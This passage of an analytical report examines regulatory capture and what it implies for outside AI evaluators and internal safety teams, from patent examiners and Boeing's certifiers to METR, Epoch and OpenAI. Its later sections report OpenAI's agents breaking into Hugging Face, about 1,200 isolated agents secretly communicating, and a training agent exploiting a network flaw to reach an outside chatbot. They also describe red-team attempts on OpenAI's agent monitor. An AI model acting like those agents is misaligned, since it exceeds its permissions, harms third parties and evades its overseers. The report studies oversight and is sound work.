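- that the industry deliberately worked for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Many claims fail on the last point because they show only that an industry benefited. Stigler himself recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects. But every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter has shown in a mathematical model that established firms can gain from regulation even when nobody has captured the regulator.

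Carpenter and Moss give the example of limits on cotton dust in American textile mills. Once the large mills had met the limits, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules could have survived because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked them. They think the evidence that the industry caused the outcome is incomplete even for the airline board, which they consider the nearest thing to a proven case.

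The first requirement is also difficult to meet. Engstrom (2013) notes that a claim of capture depends on comparing actual policy with what it would have been without capture, which nobody can observe. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could measure the public interest by the aims Congress wrote into law.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. They expect weak capture to be common and strong capture to be rare, so proof of industry influence alone is not a reason to abolish an agency. They add that industries often want enforcement weakened, a form of capture they call "corrosive", while Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep out competitors.

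Carpenter and Moss's test works well for anyone who wants to accuse a particular company or agency, but it is too demanding for someone designing an oversight system. Suppose an official goes easy on a company because she hopes to work there, though the company has never encouraged her. This is not capture under their definition, because the company did nothing deliberate, but the public still gets a poor inspection. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. A designer needs to know how often officials' decisions favour an industry, whoever is to blame.

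### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Some of the best evidence on this comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many of its examiners later join law firms that file patent applications for inventors, and they can earn much more there. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million application decisions to the examiners' later jobs.

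Patent examiners granted patents more often to firms that later hired them. The difference was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls, compared with an average grant rate of 63%. The lowest estimate allows for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. The patent office also assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

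Examiners might still have favoured their future employers for reasons unrelated to a job, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that could have hired them but didn't. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Those who later left the patent office were more lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed were not. Leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

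Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later inventors, which suggests that these patents were of lower quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern without a secret deal. The effect on the whole patent system is probably small, since examiners who later joined the profession handled only 7% of applications. But the conditions for leniency were unusually good, because every decision carried the examiner's name and went to the firm that might hire her, and busy supervisors approved most junior examiners' work with little scrutiny.

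### Why state bank supervisors were lenient

State and federal supervisors take turns inspecting many American banks every 12 or 18 months, scoring each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the scores that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors made 38%. State supervisors made more of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. Their leniency seems to have done harm, since more banks failed in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider. At an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of severe trouble later.

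The 2013 version of the team's paper found no support for industry influence as an explanation, though this pattern looks like capture and the 2012 draft partly blamed industry influence. States where more examiners went on to jobs in finance had tougher supervisors, perhaps because those examiners were more able. Standard measures of state corruption did not predict leniency.

When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, state bank supervisors were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones, apparently because they were reluctant to endanger local jobs and lending. Supervisors in states that spent less on training examiners were also more lenient. So supervisors could favour banks without being self-interested, either because they cared about their neighbours or because they didn't understand a bank's accounts.

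The evidence doesn't rule out that banks influence their regulators. State agencies get part of their funding from inspection fees, which are higher for larger banks, and they were especially lenient towards larger banks. Agarwal and colleagues note that these banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the fees may not explain the leniency. Banks can also change supervisors. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after its previous regulators had become more critical. The risk of losing the firms it regulates gives an agency a reason to be lenient, much as the risk of losing a client does for an auditor.

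### When a future job rewards toughness

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, often leave to join law firms that defend companies against it. The prospect of such a job gives them a reason to be lenient with those companies, but also a reason to be tough, because a law firm that wants expertise will look for someone who has won difficult cases.

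deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive.

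Lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher than average on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for number of SEC cases defended, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier cases. The likelihood of criminal proceedings was 6.8% higher, and that of charges against the chief executive 7.4% higher. Lawyers who left for other kinds of firm had not been unusually tough, which counts against the possibility that those who joined defence firms were simply the best lawyers.

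The study also found some signs of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case, so it would miss the much larger favour a lawyer could do a friend by never bringing one. Michael Smallberg, of a group that monitors the agency, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before that stage.

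SEC lawyers and patent examiners probably behaved so differently, even though both were hoping for jobs at law firms, because the firms wanted different things from them. A harsh SEC penalty falls on the company, and the law firm defending it may even get more work if the SEC is known to be tough. But when an examiner refuses a patent, the law firm has failed its client. SEC lawyers can also show their skill in public cases, while few people outside the firm would notice that an examiner had been rigorous.

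The studies also used different methods. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another. That comparison could miss a lawyer who was tough in general but made an exception for her future employer.

Regulators' incentives also depend on who might hire them. Firms that sue companies on behalf of investors would value toughness even more, but an article in ProMarket reports that SEC lawyers don't join them, although the work can pay about as well. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the developer she is testing resembles the patent examiner more than the SEC lawyer. If she hoped to work for an insurer that covers AI risks, she would have more reason to show how many flaws she could find.

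Hopes of an industry job can also affect officials' attitudes more than their actions. Makkai and Braithwaite studied Australian nursing-home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). Inspectors who wanted to work in the industry identified with it more and had more sympathy for its problems. Former senior managers from the industry had softer attitudes to enforcement. But these attitudes, and the inspectors' career histories and hopes, explained little of how toughly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite therefore opposed a general ban on moving between the regulator and the industry.

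They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. If that happens elsewhere, an agency could become more lenient even if no inspector changed her behavior. AI auditing could become more lenient in a similar way if developers kept rehiring the auditors who found the fewest problems.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed them as well as paying them. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually had this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

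The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the plane neared approval. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

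In 2020, a House of Representatives committee reported on the pressure on the MAX project. Boeing was racing Airbus, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

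It is harder to say whether this was capture. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress granted it in a law signed 24 days before the first crash. That law cannot explain the failure, because the FAA had already approved the MAX in 2017. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. This deception does not necessarily mean the FAA was serving Boeing, though the FAA was easier to deceive because it relied on Boeing's staff for so much of its information.

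Congress changed the system in December 2020 but didn't end it. The FAA now has to approve each person a manufacturer chooses for this work and assign advisers they can consult directly. Managers who interfere with these people can face fines. But they are still company employees, and an expert panel that Congress had asked for reported in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against them, particularly through their pay and the order of layoffs.

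### Officials who are too cautious

Some officials have reasons to regulate too much. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that officials want larger budgets, which bring them staff, status and influence. They can often get this money because their agency knows what its work costs and the legislature doesn't.

Suppose every safety test costs $6 million. The first test is worth $10 million to the legislature, the second $9 million, and each further test $1 million less. Five tests are worth $40 million and cost $30 million, and a sixth would cost more than it was worth. But the agency could offer nine tests for $54 million and nothing smaller. Nine tests are worth $54 million to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse, and the agency gets a budget almost twice as large as it should be.

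Real legislatures can ask for other options, and Lewin's survey found little evidence that officials maximise their budgets. Niskanen later put more weight on the part of the budget that officials can spend as they like. His argument is more plausible in a new, technical field, where legislators can't easily judge how much testing is enough.

Officials may also be cautious to avoid blame. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half, with little sign that the missing drugs would have been the ineffective ones. He estimated that the law left patients worse off overall, by about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions would have.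 Critics replied that the law may not have caused all of the decline, which had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

Peltzman measured the effects of the law, not the motives of the officials who applied it. But those officials would have reason to be careful, because patients harmed by an approved drug can blame the agency, while patients who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it could have helped.

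A cautious regulator doesn't always hurt the industry. Conversable Economist reports Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of the approval process much more easily than small ones. A strict agency could therefore be serving established firms, as Stigler would have predicted, which is one reason strictness is poor evidence that an agency is independent of the industry.

### What decides the direction

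Leniency and excessive caution can both come from an official who is trying to avoid trouble. Suppose she must decide whether to block a product that has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *H* be the loss if she approves a dangerous product, and *D* the loss if she blocks a safe one. She does best by blocking it when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

p > D / (H + D)

The public and the official can face very different losses from the same mistake:

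| | Loss from approving a dangerous product | Loss from blocking a safe one | Blocks if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Official blamed for every accident | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Official whose mistakes nobody traces | 5 | 10 | 67% |

The second official is far too cautious and the third far too lenient, though each is minimising her own losses. They differ because of which mistakes people notice and who complains about them. Drug officials are closer to the second. State bank supervisors were closer to the third during a recession, when everyone could see the jobs that a strict rating might endanger, while a bank's failure might be years away.

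An official's job prospects also affect how much she stands to lose by blocking a product. She has more to lose if the company that makes it might hire her. If her next employer would admire a difficult case well handled, she has less to lose and may even gain. Budgets can also make officials more lenient if their agency's money comes from firms that can switch to another regulator, or stricter if its funding grows with public fear.

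On this account, a body that tests AI models would tend to be lenient as long as developers complained loudly about delays and nobody could trace a harm to a missed flaw. One widely publicised accident could make it strict within weeks. The FAA had let Boeing's staff do most of the checking on the MAX, and it was among the last major regulators to ground the plane after the second crash. It then kept the MAX grounded for 20 months and stopped letting Boeing sign off individual planes before delivery.

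## What pressures do outside AI evaluators and auditors face?

Pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on fees from the plants they inspected. Some of the best-known AI evaluators take no fees from developers, but they cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. They also need donors, staff and public attention, and these needs can bias their findings in other directions.

### Who pays the evaluators

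According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. The mix varies a good deal between evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI. Most private evaluators are non-profits that specialise. Apollo Research focuses on deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce favours methods that look inside a model.

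METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its policy on employee donations used to be less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described it as open to gifts from developers' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It still accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

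Epoch AI, a research non-profit that builds tests of AI ability and runs models on them, sells its services to developers. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for governments and investment firms. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, because it expects them to rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means that Epoch, which measures AI progress, gains financially when investors expect more progress.

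Epoch publishes the size of its larger donations but not of its commercial contracts, so outsiders cannot work out how much it depends on OpenAI. About $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations with published amounts came from one donor, the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still rely on philanthropists who have invested in a developer. Jaan Tallinn, who has given to Epoch, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. None of this suggests that a donor has tried to influence a finding.

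Staff also move between AI developers and outside evaluators. Barnes and Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, both previously worked at OpenAI. Evaluators can move to developers for much higher pay, and Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting because AI companies' salaries have risen so fast. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but because experts are scarce, they would let people who have recently left a developer work on audits as subcontractors with narrow technical tasks. They admit that a lead auditor could then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggest that making lead auditors sign their findings might help.

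### Too few clients

With so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor would struggle to keep each client below the usual limit of 10% or 15% of its income. If one firm audited all six companies that have promised to hire outside auditors, charged them equal fees, and had no other income, each would supply 16.7% of its revenue. The firm would need seven equal clients to bring each below 15%, and ten to bring each down to 10%.

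A more realistic specialist might have two developers as clients, each paying $1 million a year. To keep each at 10% of its revenue, it would need $10 million in total, including $8 million from other sources. A large accounting firm could manage that easily, but a 20-person group that only tests frontier models could not, even though it might know far more about the subject.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients and work. A higher limit would allow more of the dependence the rule is meant to prevent. Other work is a better answer, unless it is consulting for the same developers, which they want auditors to keep strictly separate.

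A limit on fees also misses other kinds of dependence. METR would meet the limit because it gets no income from developers, but much of its work would stop if they stopped cooperating.

### Paying with access

Developers mostly decide when to give outside evaluators access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to get independent external evaluations if they can find a qualified evaluator. But signing is voluntary, and the companies still appoint the evaluator.

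Each evaluator negotiates its own confidential contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments, and that the public sometimes never learns who did them. Evaluators need a cooperative relationship with a developer to get access to its next model, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger that relationship. They also know that a blunt report could bring the developer bad press, which adds to the pressure.

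Access therefore works as a side payment even if nobody offers it as one, and it can influence an evaluator who has no interest in money. Suppose she has found a serious problem and thinks a blunt report would do 2 units more good than a softened one. But the blunt report would cut her chance of testing the developer's next model from 90% to 60%. If testing that model would do 10 units of good, she would lose an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 units by being blunt, which is more than the 2 she would gain. She softens the report because she expects that to be better for safety.

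But her reasoning is flawed, because she will face the same choice with the next model. If she softens that report too, testing that model won't do 10 units of good. Suppose it would do only 5. The expected loss from being blunt now is then 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 units she gains, so she should write the blunt report. Access is worth protecting only if the evaluator will eventually use it to say something unwelcome, which is easy to keep putting off.

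Evaluators' position has improved since the first of these arrangements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to publish its findings, and did not consider the work an audit. More recently, OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers have valuable designs to protect and thieves could try to reach them through evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they refer to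 the model by a codename.

The same precautions make it hard to study evaluators' dependence on developers for access. If a developer dropped an evaluator after a harsh draft, outsiders might never learn that the two had worked together.

### The rewards for alarm

Evaluators also have reasons to make their findings sound more alarming. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, the policy analyst Leicht argued that the news media, social media and company founders all reward frightening discoveries about what a new model can do. A finding that a model schemes in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as a finding that it schemes in 50%, so an evaluator gets little credit for the extra work of determining which is true.

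Leicht also thinks that developers benefit from some of these findings. A report that a model is alarmingly good at planning or hacking suggests that it is a powerful product, and developers can draw attention to such results in their own publications. If he is right, leniency and alarm aren't simply opposite ends of one scale. How welcome a finding is depends on its subject:

| Finding | Developer's likely reaction | Donors' and journalists' likely reaction |
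|---|---|---|
| The model has a startling new ability | Mixed, since it also advertises the model | Strong interest |
| A safeguard fails more often than the developer stated | Unwelcome | Strong interest |
| The model is less capable than the developer stated | Unwelcome | Some interest |
| The model is unremarkable and its safeguards work | Welcome, if dull | Little interest |

On this account, a self-interested evaluator would exaggerate what models can do and judge the developer's conduct leniently. Researchers could check this by comparing evaluators' old reports with what later became known about the same models.

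Many donors fund AI evaluation because they fear what AI might do, so a long run of reassuring results could weaken the case for the next grant. METR's recent growth is not clear evidence of this pressure. METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its most alarming publication of the year, an investigation of OpenAI's agents, came out twelve days later and so cannot have attracted that money. Donors may simply have noticed that AI was becoming more dangerous, which would be a good reason to fund more evaluation.

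Leicht also worries that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so those groups are in effect lobbying for work that would go to their sister organisations. He gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB-1047, a failed California bill on AI safety, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit company that evaluates models. Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced support for the bill.

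AVERI has similar connections. Its early backers include Coefficient Giving, the investor Geoff Ralston (who also supports METR), and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Other early backers are Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the licensing of IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures and certifies AI systems. Both stand to gain if governments require outside verification. Staff from Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce also helped write AVERI's main proposal for audits.

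As public choice theorists would expect, the people who know most about the service also stand to gain from a rule that requires it. But the proposal would also restrict auditors' shareholdings, side businesses and job moves, which authors who only wanted more business could have left out. Epoch avoids the problem by not lobbying or recommending policies.

Leicht would prefer evaluators to become ordinary, less mission-driven businesses that governments and civil society groups hire. That would loosen their ties to advocates. If developers hired them instead, this would recreate the conditions that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable.

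### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

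Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access or that Epoch adjusted a result. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3 and published a score of about 10%, which made its client's product look worse than OpenAI's own figure had. The two scores were not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and may have let it use more computing power.

The payment seems to have affected what Epoch could tell people about the benchmark, rather than how it scored a model. That was still harmful, because for six weeks anyone who read about FrontierMath would have thought that no developer had seen the test, and the people who could have objected did not know they had reason to.

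Epoch AI now promises to disclose its sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It has kept working with OpenAI, which in 2026 commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data. Its other clients include OpenAI's competitors, whose models people also compare using FrontierMath.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

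In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI paid no fee, but provided free use of its models that METR values at roughly $400,000.
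- The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add.
- They agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general terms and state whether anything important was missing.

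OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

Readers of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* disagreed about whether to call it independent. One commenter wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR next time. The commenter blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. Others objected to the narrow scope, and to analysing the evidence with an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. In reply, one reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data, and another thought that even a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone.

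Those return visits are good evidence of what outsiders can achieve without formal power. The investigators began with agents' records that OpenAI had selected, and said in their first draft that they could not tell how complete the selection was. On their second visit, they took a random sample of the agents' messages to one another. Fifteen were about the attack, but the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that its original selection covered about 30% of the activity. It then supplied roughly 1,200 records, some of which the investigators already had, and the final set included the agents responsible for over 95% of the messages.

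OpenAI may have wanted a thorough investigation from the start, but it also risked a published report stating that the investigators had seen less than a third of the evidence. METR had some leverage because it had the right to describe a report's limitations, even though OpenAI could remove other material.

In a footnote to the report, the investigators admit that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

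The investigators experienced access dependence themselves, and they had the same public-spirited reason to protect their access as the evaluator who softens a report to protect her next test. The footnote can only cover the influence they noticed, not any unconscious bias.

It is hard to argue that the investigators hid the main story. They reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One of them also wrote a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agreement evidently allowed the investigators to express alarm. A sceptic could reply that the footnote concerns how the report treats OpenAI's own conduct.

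Neither of the developers METR criticised this year has stopped giving it access. After METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May, Anthropic still let it test Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in the autumn. In October, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The attempt had revealed several new weaknesses in the system.

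So the fear of losing access may be exaggerated, at least for METR. But a developer would look worse dropping METR than dropping any other evaluator. A smaller group without METR's reputation or $71 million would have more reason to worry.

### What evaluators disclose

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard is AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, under AEF-1 payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators should be free to choose their methods and should disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

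The members gain from some of this, because a shared standard makes it harder for a developer to play one evaluator off against another and sets the members apart from cheaper competitors. In these respects, their interests seem to match the public's.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. But in *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper found that most of the published AI evaluations they examined left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. They propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card" that states these facts and the evaluation's scope, methods, reviewers and safeguards against interference.

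An audit card would have exposed the problem with FrontierMath on the first day, because the fact that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had seen most of the answers fits on one line. An evaluator's dependence on developers for access is harder to disclose usefully. Almost every evaluator of unreleased models could truthfully write that it hopes to be invited back, so readers would soon learn to skip the sentence.

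METR's footnote is more useful than that, because readers can learn from it which way the report may have been slanted, though not how far. OpenAI could help them find out by giving the same records to a second team that has no wish to work with OpenAI again, and letting that team publish its own account. The two reports would probably agree on what the agents did, and any difference in how they described OpenAI would give some idea of how METR's concern for its relationships had affected its report.

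## What pressures do safety teams inside AI companies face?

Members of an AI developer's safety team check the company that sets their pay and can fire them. An outside evaluator who criticises the developer may lose access to its next model, whereas the safety team already has that access, often months before any outsider. The six companies that promised the White House they would have outside auditors also promised internal safety teams, so a good deal of oversight will depend on these employees.

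### Stock, bosses and computing power

AI companies usually pay their technical staff partly in stock. Suppose a safety researcher holds $2 million of her employer's shares and expects that delaying the next model would cut their value by 5%. If the company delays on her recommendation, she expects to lose $100,000. Her shares therefore give her a financial reason to report that the model is safe to launch, even if nobody offers her a side payment to do so.

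The researcher's expected loss from recommending a delay is smaller if other people share the decision. If her recommendation makes a delay only 10 percentage points more likely, it costs her $10,000 on average. An executive who holds $200 million of stock and makes the final decision would lose $10 million by delaying. So stock may affect the researcher's findings less than it affects what her bosses do with them.

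Shares also give her a reason for caution, since an accident would hurt the company. Suppose an accident would cut the share price by 40%, and a delay would prevent it. If she considers only her shares, she should favour the delay when the chance of an accident is above 5/40, or 12.5%. But if the accident would also do ten times as much harm to outsiders as to shareholders, the delay is worthwhile overall when the chance is above about 1.1%. When the chance is between those two figures, her shares give her a reason to support a release that is bad for the public.

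Anthropic's staff can now track the value of their shares daily. The company went public in November 2026, and on the 20th its shares traded near their offer price of $83 before closing at $88.91, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). A holding worth $2 million at the offer price was worth about $142,000 more by the close. One day's trading can therefore change an employee's wealth by more than a delay would cost them, but a daily price also makes it easier for staff to see how bad news about a model affects their savings.

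OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, describes a reporting line in unusual detail. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each major model and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. The same person controls the resources for safeguards and makes the final decision on release, with or without the group's advice. Members who want another term therefore depend on the person who decides on releases. Boeing's authorised certifiers also depended on the company they were checking but, unlike OpenAI's group, they acted on behalf of a government agency.

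Safety teams also compete with products for computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that a few weeks after publishing that estimate, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. During such a shortage, a safety team that wants more monitoring has to ask for computing power that could serve paying customers.

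### People who gave up money to speak

Many safety researchers took their jobs because they feared what AI might do, so they may need less supervision than people who came for the pay. They also care what other safety researchers think of them. These peers, many of whom work elsewhere, would probably think less of someone who hid a serious flaw.

Some safety staff have shown that they will give up a great deal. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month he resigned.

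OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Jacob Hilton, who left in 2023, signed and later wrote that he did so only to keep his shares. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them, released former staff from their promises, and said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and would not do so. Anthropic also admitted using non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

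Good motives made some people at OpenAI speak out, but the penalty still had an effect. Kokotajlo was willing to lose 17 times as much as the researcher in the example, so losing her $100,000 would probably not have swayed him. Hilton cared about the same dangers, but the threat Kokotajlo faced kept him quiet for a year.

Resigning also takes a principled person off the team. If the most worried employees leave first, as the tougher nursing-home inspectors did in Australia, those who stay will on average be more comfortable with the company's decisions. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years and later founded AVERI. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he says that companies "kind of write their own rules". Some AI company employees donate to AVERI, and Brundage calls them "people who know where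 the bodies are buried", so some insiders evidently want outsiders to check their employers.

The best-known complaints from staff are about rushed tests and unwelcome warnings, rather than hidden results. In 2024, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. The lack of stories about hidden results is only slightly reassuring, because a company that allows too little time for testing will find fewer bad results to hide.

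### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work for safety reasons several times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, then restored it in limited form after building new tests and better monitoring.

On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays".

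At the same time, OpenAI introduced a rule that its safety, security and research teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. A rule like this helps an overseer who is afraid of annoying her bosses, because she no longer has to prove that stopping is right.

On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network's settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. That seems much longer than the August rule allowed, though the delay may have had a technical cause. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central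 system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order.

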